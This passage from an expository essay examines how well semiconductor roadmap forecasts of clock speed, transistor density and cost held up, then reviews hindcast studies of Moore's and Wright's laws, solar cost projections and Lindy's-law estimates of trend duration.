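| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | – | 3.8 GHz (Pentium 4) |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz (Core 2 Extreme) |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 4.2 GHz (Core i7-6700K) |
| 2022 | – | 14.3 GHz | 5.8 GHz (Core i9-13900K) |

The 2001 forecast did well for three years. It started a little below the speed of Intel's chips and was within about 5% of it at the end of 2004, which gave readers good reason to trust it at the time. But the forecast was more than twice the actual speed by 2007 and almost seven times the actual speed by 2016. Three accurate years were weak evidence about the next twelve because the forecast depended on falling voltages, and chipmakers had not yet reached the limits of cheap cooling.

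Desktop chips are an imperfect comparison because the roadmap described the fastest processors of any kind. IBM's POWER6 server processor ran at 4.7 GHz in 2007, so the revised forecast started from a speed that someone had achieved. But even with unusually expensive cooling, IBM's mainframe processors reached only 5.5 GHz in 2012, below the 2007 forecast of 6.8 GHz for that year.

The experts were slow to revise their forecasts. Intel canceled a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4 in October 2004, but the roadmap's 2005 edition still had clock speed growing as fast as transistor speed, at about 17% a year. In one respect it was more optimistic than the 2001 edition. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) put the minimum clock cycle at 12 gate delays, down from 16 in 2001 (a gate delay is the time a signal takes to pass through one standard logic gate). For transistors of a given speed, this change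 alone raises the forecast frequency by a third.

The forecasters cut their clock speed forecast in 2007, but by too little. The forecast for 2016 fell from 28.8 GHz to 9.2 GHz, which was still more than double the speed of Intel's chip. The lower starting point accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in that drop, and the lower growth rate for a factor of about 2.2. Nickel found expected growth of only 4% a year in the 2011 edition, though he was unsure how to compare the figures because the roadmap had also changed what it measured. Each time, the forecasters accepted the slowdown that had already happened but assumed that much of the old growth would continue. With the nodes, they had kept expecting the old, slower pace to return. Both errors came from giving too much weight to the long-run trend.

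### What the experts knew in 2001

The 2001 forecast considered the causes of the trend rather than simply extrapolating it. Frequency had historically doubled with each generation, and the design group split that doubling into two nearly equal factors, about 1.4 from faster transistors and about 1.4 from doing less work in each clock cycle.

A processor handles an instruction in a series of steps separated by clock pulses, and the longest step limits the clock speed. Designers can raise that limit with the same transistors by splitting the work into more, shorter steps, a technique called pipelining. Between the 180- and 130-nanometer nodes, they shortened the clock cycle from about 32 gate delays to 26.

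Designers could not keep reducing the number of gate delays per clock cycle for long. A clock cannot produce clean pulses less than six to eight gate delays apart, and each extra pipeline step adds two or three delays for the circuit that holds the intermediate result. The design group put the practical minimum at 14 to 16 delays, because a processor had to be able to read its nearest memory or add two 64-bit numbers within one cycle. Going from 26 delays to 16 would make the clock about 1.6 times faster, less than a generation and a half of progress at the old rate.

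The group therefore assumed that this source of growth would run out at the 90-nanometer node and that frequency would then rise only as fast as transistor speed. Moore had used the same method in 1975, when he divided the growth in components per chip into its causes and subtracted the one that was nearly exhausted. The group correctly predicted a slowdown but underestimated its size. Transistor speed, the remaining source of growth, also had a limit, because faster transistors helped only if the chip could get rid of the heat.

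Kahng knew about that limit too. In 2002 he told students that the "speed knob" and the "power knob" were both "running out", and that by 2016 designers would have to manage power 25 times better. The design group also warned in the 2001 edition, just after discussing clock speed, that if designers kept using existing techniques, processors would exceed the limits of their packaging by a factor of more than 20 by the end of the roadmap.

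The roadmap's tables also show the conflict. In them, frequency rises 17-fold between 2001 and 2016, while the square of the voltage falls to about 0.13 of its starting value. By P = C · V² · f, these two changes alone would multiply power by about 2.3, but the tables allowed power to rise only from 130 watts to 288, a factor of 2.2. Even with the large cuts in voltage, the forecast clock speeds would use all of the allowed power, leaving none for leakage or for the added capacitance of many more transistors. The tables had much the same problem as the three forecasts from Moore's 1964 panel, which could not all be true.

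In the 2005 edition, the expected overshoot was smaller, nearly fourfold by 2020. The two editions cover different periods, but the later one also assumed better cooling. The 2001 edition put the limit of affordable packaging at 50 watts per square centimeter by the end of its period, and the 2005 edition put it at 200. By 2007 the experts were limiting the largest processors to 64 watts per square centimeter, close to the 2001 figure.

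### Failed prediction or ambitious target?

Nickel noticed that the roadmap's section on clock speed gave three reasons in 2001 why frequency could not keep doubling, and four in 2003 and 2005. The maximum power a chip could use was not among them until 2007. He found the delay "very puzzling", since the industry plainly understood the physics.

Nickel's observation needs some qualification. One of the four reasons in the 2005 edition was that the heat limits of affordable packaging discouraged designers from splitting the work into very short steps, known as pipelining. But the edition did not yet treat heat as a limit on the 17% a year that the experts expected from faster transistors, so Nickel is right about the part that mattered most for the forecast.

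He wrote to several people in the industry and asked whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the break or had simply set aggressive targets until "admitting defeat became inevitable". Most who replied explained the technical causes. Only Dennard addressed the question. He said he could not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts, and added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." Dennard thought Texas Instruments had quit much too early.

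Dennard's answer is a reasonable defense of the engineers. If a company prepares for a 10 GHz chip that never comes, it wastes some research money, but if it gives up and a rival succeeds, it may lose its market. A target can therefore be sensible even when it is unlikely to be met. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) observed that companies often treated the main tables as targets to beat, which helps explain why nodes arrived early. It also means that anyone who needed a realistic forecast, such as a software company planning for faster machines, should not have treated the roadmap's clock speed figure as a prediction.

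The 2007 revision suggests that the clock figures had served as both requirement and prediction. That year, the transistor group kept its target of making transistors 17% faster each year, but the design group cut its forecast for annual growth in clock speed to 8%, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of about 200 watts per chip. The two rates had previously been the same, so the target for transistors had also been used as the forecast for whole processors. The 2001 edition warned against treating its numbers as certain, so it did not mislead readers about their status. But the design group also described its work as extrapolating from consistent models, and by that standard the clock forecast failed.

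One of Kahng's slides shows a lower forecast from the 2000 update, for a scenario in which designers made no improvements apart from shrinking the transistor's gate. From 0.6 GHz in 1999, frequency would double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, which works out to about 6 GHz in 2016. This was far closer to the outcome than the official forecast of 28.8 GHz, but partly by luck. The scenario gave only about 1.4 GHz for 2004, when Intel was selling 3.8 GHz chips. The forecasters had underestimated how much pipelining could still add and overestimated how long faster transistors would speed up the clock, and the two errors largely canceled out.

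### From faster processors to more of them

The number of transistors per chip kept growing after clock speed stopped rising. The ITRS's *Design* (2007), the roadmap chapter on how engineers design chips, still described transistor counts as rising exponentially, and growth in transistor density slowed only later. Engineers had more transistors with each generation but could no longer use them to run a single processor much faster.

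Making that processor more complex was not a good alternative. The 2001 and 2005 editions cite Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a new processor design takes up two to three times the area of the old one on the same manufacturing process but delivers only 1.4 to 1.6 times the performance. Designers instead put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

The power formula explains the appeal of multiple cores. In an example the design group gave in 2001, a chip replaces one core with two identical ones that run at half the frequency and half the voltage. Together they can do as much work per second as the original, but their power is 2 · C · (V/2)² · (f/2), which is a quarter of C · V² · f. Designers later could not save this much power, because leakage kept them from halving the voltage, but they could still run each core somewhat slower and cooler than a single fast one.

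The group expected chips with several cores to begin at the 130-nanometer node, and the number of cores to double with each generation after that. Core counts did rise, and in 2007 the group wrote that the industry had "fully entered the era of multi-core designs". But the predicted rate was too high for ordinary computers. Five doublings between 2001 and 2016 would have turned one core into 32, while the Core i7-6700K desktop processor had four. Server processors, which handle many separate requests at once, had more than 20.

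The break therefore mattered more for some forecasts than for others. A forecaster who extrapolated transistor counts from 2001 would have correctly predicted continued exponential growth, but would have been badly wrong if they had used those counts to predict how fast an ordinary program would run, because the link between transistor counts and program speed had depended on Dennard scaling.

Several cores speed up a program only if programmers can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast. Much of the work of improving performance therefore shifted from chip makers to programmers. In 2007 the design group estimated that software could account for 80% or more of the cost of developing an embedded system (a computer built into another product), and it gave the arrival of multicore chips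 as one reason.

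## Transistor density, rising costs and the end of the shared roadmap

Growth in transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area, slowed much more gradually than growth in clock speed, and it slowed earlier for some companies than for others. Because the slowdown had no clear date, people still disagree about whether Moore's law has ended.

### A longer wait for each generation

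In 2017 Intel published the peak transistor density of its recent manufacturing processes, along with its target for the upcoming 10 nm process. The table gives these figures in millions per square millimeter, with the year Intel began selling chips from each process in volume.

| Process | Year | Density | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 2007 | 3.3 | – |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 7.5 | 2.3× |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 15.3 | 2.0× |
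| 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 | 2.5× |
| 10 nm | 2019 | 100.8 | 2.7× |

From 2007 to 2014 transistor density doubled every two years, as Moore had forecast in 1975. The interval between generations had already begun to lengthen, however, and density stayed on trend only because Intel increased it more than usual in the move to 14 nm. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the interval was now closer to two and a half years than two, and he postponed the 10 nm process to the second half of 2017.

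Intel tried to make up time in the same way at 10 nm. The new lines were too fine for its machines to print in a single exposure, so it had to split each pattern among several masks and print them in turn, a technique called multiple patterning. Each extra exposure added cost and another chance of misalignment. Intel sold a few 10 nm processors in 2018 but reached high volume only in 2019, and Krzanich blamed the delay partly on the ambitious density target. At that pace, density was doubling about every three and a half years.

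The rest of the industry had not yet slowed as much. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, advertised logic density gains of 2, 1.6 and 1.8 times for the three main generations after its 16 nm process. Together these gains multiplied density by about 5.8 between 2015 and 2020, again a doubling every two years. A forecaster who watched only Intel would have seen the trend slow about five years before it slowed at TSMC.

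### Machines and wafers that missed their dates

Intel's 10 nm process would have needed fewer exposures with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers instead of 193. The 2001 ITRS predicted that optical lithography would fall short from the 45 nm node, around 2010, and named EUV as one possible successor. An industry group led by Intel completed a prototype EUV machine that year and hoped for EUV chips by 2005 or 2006. By 2011 the ITRS predicted EUV in 2013 for memory and 2015 for processors. Samsung began volume production with EUV in 2018, and TSMC in 2019.

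The industry kept shrinking features without EUV, but at a higher cost. The 2011 edition included a model of how many masks a processor would need. The number would peak at 65 if EUV arrived in 2015 and at nearly 80 if it arrived in 2017.

Larger wafers should have offset some of the rising cost. A 450-millimeter wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimeter one, so a factory could make more chips with each pass through its machines. The roadmap's 2001 edition projected high-volume use around 2013. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to target production in 2015 or 2016, and in 2011 five companies committed $4.4 billion to the project. The 2011 edition reported that its target dates remained "fundamentally unchanged". But ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, suspended its 450 mm work in 2013, and no chip maker has built a production factory for the larger wafers.

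A shared date, a consortium and billions of dollars were therefore not enough to make this forecast self-fulfilling. Suppliers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the factory, and only a few customers were large enough to buy the new ones.

Transistor gates also shrank more slowly than planned. Semiconductor Digest reported that the 2001 roadmap projected a gate length of nine nanometers for 2016, about the length of the smallest experimental transistors at the time. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), the final roadmap's chapter on continued scaling, put the 2015 gate length at 24 nanometers.

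The roadmap was too pessimistic about flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. One scenario in the 2011 edition projected that manufacturers would stack eight layers of memory cells in 2016 and perhaps 128 by 2026, but they reached 128 about seven years early.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2001 | Forecast in 2011 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV in production | EUV or another successor needed around 2010 | 2013 for memory, 2015 for processors | 2018–2019 |
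| 450 mm wafers in volume | around 2013 | 2015–2016 | never |
| Processor gate length | 9 nm in 2016 | 17 nm in 2015 | 24 nm in 2015 |
| Layers in flash memory | – | 8 in 2016, 128 by 2026 | 128 by 2019, over 300 by 2025 |

### The final roadmap

The last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), dated 2015, came out in July 2016. Its experts expected that shrinking transistors would no longer be economical for companies after 2021. The previous edition had still included shrinking in its long-term forecast, as Digital News Asia's *Doomsday prediction for transistors* points out. Although the roadmap covered 15 years, it forecast this break in the trend only about five years before the expected date.

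MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) interpreted the report as the industry's recognition that Moore's law was about to end. In a passage quoted by HPCwire, however, the report criticized "alarmist publications" and argued that the trend had lasted fifty years by "morphing from one scaling method to another". Chip makers had replaced one type of transistor with another several times, and had adopted new materials and shapes when simple shrinking stopped working. The next method would be stacking transistors in layers.

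This history is good evidence that engineers often find a new method when an old one is exhausted. It is weaker evidence that transistors will keep getting cheaper, because a new method can increase density without lowering the cost of each transistor. Stacking increased density and also made each cell cheaper in flash memory, where manufacturers deposit many uniform layers, cut holes through the whole stack and form the cells in every layer together. Processor circuits are less regular, so a factory would have to build and pattern each layer of transistors in turn. Semiconductor Digest therefore warned that stacked transistors would come with "proportionally increasing cost".

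Stacking also doesn't increase the power a chip can use. In *More Moore*, the ITRS noted that the number of logic gates on a chip doubled with each node while the power budget of a phone processor stayed the same, which limited the share of gates that could work at once. This limit is a lasting effect of the end of Dennard scaling, and a second layer of transistors would reduce that share further.

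### Fewer companies, private plans

The number of companies that could use a shared roadmap had fallen. *ITRS roadmap predicts end of process miniaturisation by 2021* (Tyson, 2016), citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that 19 companies developed and manufactured leading-edge transistors in 2001. By 2016, only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries remained. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in 2018, which left three.

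Factory costs explain much of this decline. A leading factory cost roughly $1 billion in the mid-1990s and about $20 billion by the early 2020s, though part of the increase reflects larger factories. An EUV machine costs well over $100 million. A company has to sell enough chips to cover these costs, and with each generation fewer companies did.

In the 1990s dozens of chip makers and their suppliers had planned their investments around the roadmap's common dates. With only four customers left, a supplier could learn each one's plans directly, under a confidentiality agreement. Customers could also pay for the development they needed, as Intel, TSMC and Samsung did in 2012 when they bought shares in ASML and helped to fund its research on EUV and 450 mm machines. A public schedule, by contrast, would have shown rivals when each company expected to be ready. Semiconductor Digest observed that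 every leading company now had a secret internal roadmap and little reason to compare it with the others.

The roadmap's published dates had also become less useful as companies took different routes. Intel announced its FinFET process in 2011, four years ahead of the roadmap's date at the time.

Gargini, one of the organizers, gave Semiconductor Digest another reason for the change. He said that by 2010, as tablets became popular, he could see that the roadmap needed to start from what products required. The committee replaced its 17 working groups with seven teams, several of which studied whole systems instead of transistors. That explains why the roadmap became broader, but not why the leading manufacturers stopped sharing their plans.

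In May 2016 the engineering society IEEE announced a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), also led by Gargini. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) describes the IRDS as a continuation of the earlier roadmaps that also covers data centers and quantum computing. The IRDS still includes transistor forecasts, but the leading companies no longer schedule their investments by them, as they did with the earlier roadmaps in the 1990s.

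### More researchers for each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling transistor density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the effective number of researchers from research spending and defined research productivity as the growth rate of density divided by that number. Because density grew at a roughly constant rate, productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's article on an earlier version of the study, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), puts the decline at about 6.8% a year.

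At that rate of decline, each doubling, which typically took two years, needed about 15% more researchers than the last. If the number of researchers had stopped growing and each doubling had instead taken 15% more time than the last, the doubling time would have risen from two years to about four over the next 13 years. This rough model shows how a trend sustained by growing effort can slow gradually when the effort levels off. Clock speed did not slow gradually in this way because it reached a heat limit that extra research could not quickly remove.

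Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds far more density than the first did and unsurprisingly takes more people. The objection matters for whether researchers have become less productive in any ordinary sense, but it does not help a forecaster who extends an exponential trend. The forecast assumes that the next doubling will arrive on time, which requires somebody to pay for the additional researchers.

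As the blog Nintil notes, Bloom and colleagues took steady growth in density as given and measured what it cost. Their result is therefore compatible with density following a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic plot.

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

A transistor's manufacturing cost is the cost of processing an area of silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. The National Academies explained that each transistor became cheaper because processing costs per square centimeter had risen slowly compared with the gains from smaller features. *More Moore* set a goal of continuing this decline at future nodes. A wafer could cost up to 25% more if it held twice as many transistors. At that limit, each transistor would cost 62.5% as much as before (1.25 / 2).

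In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) takes the law to mean this continuous fall in cost. He estimates that the cost of a transistor historically fell by 20 to 30% a year and presents evidence that progress later slowed. Some companies that bought chips from contract manufacturers had complained since about 2012 that the newest transistors were no longer cheaper. Intel maintained in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling, because its large density gains more than offset the higher cost of wafers. But that argument relied partly on the 10 nm process, which was not yet in volume production.

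The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel disputed official US statistics that seemed to show processor prices had almost stopped falling. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* explains that the statisticians tracked the listed price of the same product over time and entered each new chip as a separate item. If a new chip was much faster than the old one but cost the same, the index did not reflect the improvement. This mattered more once Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips. When Byrne and his colleagues adjusted for measured performance, they found that prices had fallen by about 42% a year between 2009 and 2013.

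That is strong evidence against the official index, but it does not show that transistors kept getting cheaper at the old rate. Buyers can get more performance per dollar because designs improve or sellers accept smaller profit margins, even if manufacturing costs stay the same. Flamm asked about manufacturing costs, while the three economists asked what buyers got for their money, so their answers can differ. Better data would help, but in a 2017 talk Flamm said private price data were getting worse, probably because of the industry's consolidation.

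### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Companies kept shrinking transistors after 2021. TSMC began volume production of its 3 nm generation at the end of 2022 and of its 2 nm generation in late 2025. The improved 3 nm version that most customers use made logic circuits 1.6 times as dense as at 5 nm, but the on-chip memory cells did not shrink at all, so a typical chip became only about 1.3 times as dense. The 2 nm generation added about 15%. Together, these steps increased density by a factor of 1.5 in five and a half years. At that pace, density would take more than nine years to double. The density of logic circuits alone would take about six.

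The final roadmap's economic forecast was more accurate. TSMC does not publish its prices, but analysts and the trade press have put a wafer at roughly $17,000 for the 5 nm generation, $20,000 for 3 nm and $30,000 for 2 nm. Dividing the changes in price by the changes in density suggests that a transistor was about 10% cheaper at 3 nm than at 5 nm, then about 30% more expensive at 2 nm than at 3 nm. These figures are rough and include the profit of a company with few rivals, but they are far from the roadmap's target of a 35 to 40% cost reduction per node. Customers buy the new chips anyway because TSMC advertises 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, which is valuable in a phone or a data center.

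The final roadmap's technical dates were again too early. Its date for transistors with the gate wrapped all the way around the channel was about 2019, but Samsung introduced them in 2022, and TSMC and Intel in 2025. Processors with several layers of transistors built on top of one another are still in development. For now, manufacturers mostly stack finished chips or join them side by side in one package.

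Node names, which once referred to the half-pitch of a memory chip, hide the slowdown. By 2011 the roadmap listed a half-pitch of 22 nanometers for flash, 36 for DRAM and 38 for processors, whose gates were 24 nanometers long. It had stopped using the term "technology node" because no single number could describe all three kinds of chip, and it criticized the confusion in press releases. Companies kept using node names and reduced the number by about 30% each time, as if every length had shrunk. No important dimension of a 2 nm chip measures two nanometers, and its most closely spaced wires repeat about every 20 nanometers or more. If the names were literal, going from 3 nm to 2 nm would make a chip 2.25 times as dense, rather than the actual 1.15 times. Extrapolating node names would therefore show steady progress even after improvement in the underlying measurements had slowed.

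The number of transistors per package has kept growing much faster than transistor density. Nvidia's main data-center processor had 80 billion transistors in 2022, and the one it announced for 2026 has 336 billion, a doubling about every two years. About one of those two doublings comes from putting two chips, each the largest a lithography machine can print, into one package, which is costly because it takes twice as much silicon.

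| Quantity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package (Nvidia) | 2022–2026 | 4.2× |
| Density of a typical chip (TSMC) | 2020–2025 | 1.5× |
| Price per transistor (TSMC, estimated) | 5 nm to 2 nm | about 20% higher |

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, and days later Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, declared it alive. Huang meant the performance a customer could buy for the same money, while Gelsinger meant the number of transistors in a package, which Intel hoped to raise to a trillion by 2030. Each also had a commercial interest in his claim, since Nvidia was defending its higher prices and Intel was raising money for factories. By the end of 2023 Gelsinger himself was saying that the doubling time had lengthened to about three years.

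## How well simple extrapolation has predicted other technologies

Chips are only one case, and people study them largely because their trend lasted so long. To learn how far to trust extrapolation in general, researchers have applied the same simple rules to many technologies, including low-tech ones.

### Forecasting the past

Researchers usually test extrapolation with a hindcast, in which they forecast the years after some past date using only data from before it, then compare the forecasts with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of annual data on inflation-adjusted unit cost and the amount produced.

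They compared six forecasting rules, two of which are in wide use. The first generalizes Moore's law, so that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. The other is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building airplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. If t is time and x is cumulative production, then

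Moore: cost = B · e^(−at)

Wright: cost = B · x^(−w)

where B, a and w are constants that the forecaster fits to the data.

The hindcasts produced 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The error model that Nagy and colleagues fitted implies that a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. They dropped from the comparison a more elaborate rule that combined time and production, because its forecasts were very erratic even though it fitted past costs well.

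Moore's and Wright's laws made almost equally accurate forecasts because production usually grew exponentially too. If cumulative production x grows at a constant rate g and cost falls at a rate a, the two formulas describe the same curve, with Wright's exponent w = a/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cost of solar panels fell at a continuous rate of 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew at 31.8%. The ratio of these rates is 0.38, which matches the w found by fitting Wright's law directly. Cost therefore fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

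Lafond and colleagues also gave Wright's law a large advantage in hindcasts on 51 technologies by supplying it with the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

If production growth slowed, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law would be right. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about trends whose inputs keep growing steadily, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens when the inputs level off.

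### How the error grows

A forecast is more useful if it comes with an estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating a cost trend as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that a shock in one year has no effect on the next, so costs return to the line. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the effect of every shock is permanent.

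To forecast h years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then add h times that average to the latest value. Their forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks arrive in each of the h years. Independent variances add, so the shocks contribute h · K².
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake by h, which multiplies its variance by h², so this contributes K² · h²/m.

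Adding them gives

error variance = K² · (h + h²/m)

The two parts are equal when h = m. When h is larger, the forecast looks further ahead than the data goes back, and most of the error comes from having the wrong slope. Moore's 1965 forecast looked ten years ahead from six years of data, so by this formula more than 60% of its error variance came from uncertainty about the slope.

Suppose a product costs $1 today, and its cost has a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, the values Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels. The table shows the median forecast and the range that should contain the true cost 95% of the time, for a short record and a long one.

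| Years ahead | Median forecast | h + h²/m, with m = 5 | 95% range, 5 yearly changes | 95% range, 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.90 | 1.2 | $0.66–1.25 | $0.67–1.22 |
| 5 | $0.61 | 10 | $0.24–1.54 | $0.30–1.23 |
| 10 | $0.37 | 30 | $0.07–1.84 | $0.13–1.06 |

With the short record, the error variance of a ten-year forecast is 25 times that of a one-year forecast, so the range is five times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The long record makes hardly any difference to the one-year forecast, but over ten years a forecaster with the short record can't rule out that the cost will nearly double.

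Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the forecaster knows K exactly and that the shocks are independent. Five yearly changes give only a rough estimate of K, and Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years. Their approximate formula corrects for both problems, which widens the ten-year range for the short record from a factor of 5 on either side of the median to a factor of almost 20.

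Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, forecasting up to 20 years ahead from only the previous five yearly changes. The 6,391 forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts. But their variance was about twice what independent shocks would produce, so Farmer and Lafond added a single correlation parameter for all the technologies and chose its value to match the errors. When they instead estimated the parameter separately for each technology and averaged the results, the predicted errors were too small. The test therefore supports the predicted growth of errors more strongly than the overall width of the forecast ranges.

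Some of these technologies went through trend breaks, and the measured errors include their effects. Using more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, made the forecasts more accurate. If rates of progress often changed permanently, the older data should have made the forecasts worse. But over the longest forecast horizons, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

Faster trends had larger shocks. For transistors, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes has a 95% range of a factor of 13 either way, compared with a factor of 5 for solar panels. But transistor costs are also expected to fall by a factor of about 150 over those ten years. At the expected pace, a factor of 13 is about five years of progress for transistors, while a factor of 5 is about sixteen years for solar panels. With a fast trend, a forecaster can be fairly sure of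 the direction and is mostly uncertain about when costs will reach a given level.

### Solar power

Solar power allows a direct comparison between trend extrapolation and more elaborate methods. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams had produced them using large models of energy and the economy, of the kind that inform international climate policy. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year.

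Over the decade, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23%, compared with an actual fall of about 80%. Extending solar power's long-run rate of decline, roughly 10% a year, would have given a fall of 65%, which is also too pessimistic but much closer.

The teams used the models mainly to compare policies and did not intend their projections as forecasts. Still, many of these models contain Wright's law, but the modelers overrode it with limits on how fast anyone could build solar plants and with "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those floors. Moore had also overruled his own calculation in 1975, though his judgment made the forecast too optimistic.

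Way and colleagues ran hindcasts with a version of Wright's law that includes error ranges. Most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. But the hindcasts used the true figures for later construction, so they test the link between production and cost rather than a complete forecast. Stronger evidence comes from a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, that used Wright's law without error ranges. It was more accurate than any of the projections from the large models.

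Experts did not forecast energy technology costs better than simple extrapolation did. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) evaluated experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies against forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The laws' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, one of the research institutes involved. But both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six.

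The researchers warned against concluding that trend models usually beat experts. Their longest forecasts covered ten years. Government support and growing markets also helped several of the technologies at the same time, so the five similar misses are not independent evidence.

Experts may be more useful when they describe a technology's traits than when they forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing, then assigned the technology a rate of cost decline typical of others with similar traits. It reports that when they checked the method on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

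### Which technologies have data

These hindcasts probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. The cost data come mostly from published studies of technologies that improved, since people rarely compile long price records for products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose which to remove using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly flat after inflation. The hindcasts therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that keep improving.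 A forecaster who has seen only a few years of improvement doesn't yet know whether it will continue.

The sample is also a poor match for very fast trends. Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and most of these improved by less than 10% a year. Only transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing improved by more than 30% a year. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of raw materials.

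For a young technology, the choice of model can matter more than the data. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) modeled the cost of electrolyzers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, and varied whether each type of electrolyzer and each region benefits from the others' production experience or only from its own. All the versions were plausible, but they led to widely different cost forecasts.

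A short test can also miss a break in the trend. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the study's forecast range, although Intel's 10 nm process was years late by then. If the doubling time lengthens from two years to three, the count after four years is only 37% below the old trend.

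Nearly all these series measure cost rather than ability. A watt of solar capacity was the same thing in 1980 as in 2020, so its price is comparable across decades. Such comparability is unusual even among cost measures. Farmer and Lafond point out that the televisions in their data improved greatly in quality, which the price per television does not reflect. Measures of what a technology can do depend even more on the choice of test, and steadily falling prices are only indirect evidence that such measures will also follow a steady trend.

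### How long a trend lasts

The random-walk model assumes that drift stays constant, so it gives no probability that the trend will end. In his blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander proposes estimating this probability with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This method requires no knowledge of what causes the trend. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, expects it to last about another seven years, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

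The figure follows from a short derivation. Suppose a trend will last L years in total and someone observes it at a random moment, after T years. The share of its life that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend will end within another t years if L is less than T + t, which means that the share already passed is greater than T/(T+t). The probability of that is

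1 − T/(T+t) = t/(T+t)

For T = 7 and t = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance rises to 42% within five years, 50% within seven, and 59% within ten. So under this rule, the trend is likely to last another two years but unlikely to last another ten.

Applying the formula to a particular trend also requires assuming that the forecaster has no idea beforehand whether such trends last for months or centuries. Formally, the forecaster must consider a total lifetime of 5 to 10 years as likely as one of 50 to 100. The remaining lifetime then follows a Pareto distribution, in which very long lifetimes are rare but not negligible. Alexander assumes this distribution and admits that he doesn't know what it would mean for AI.

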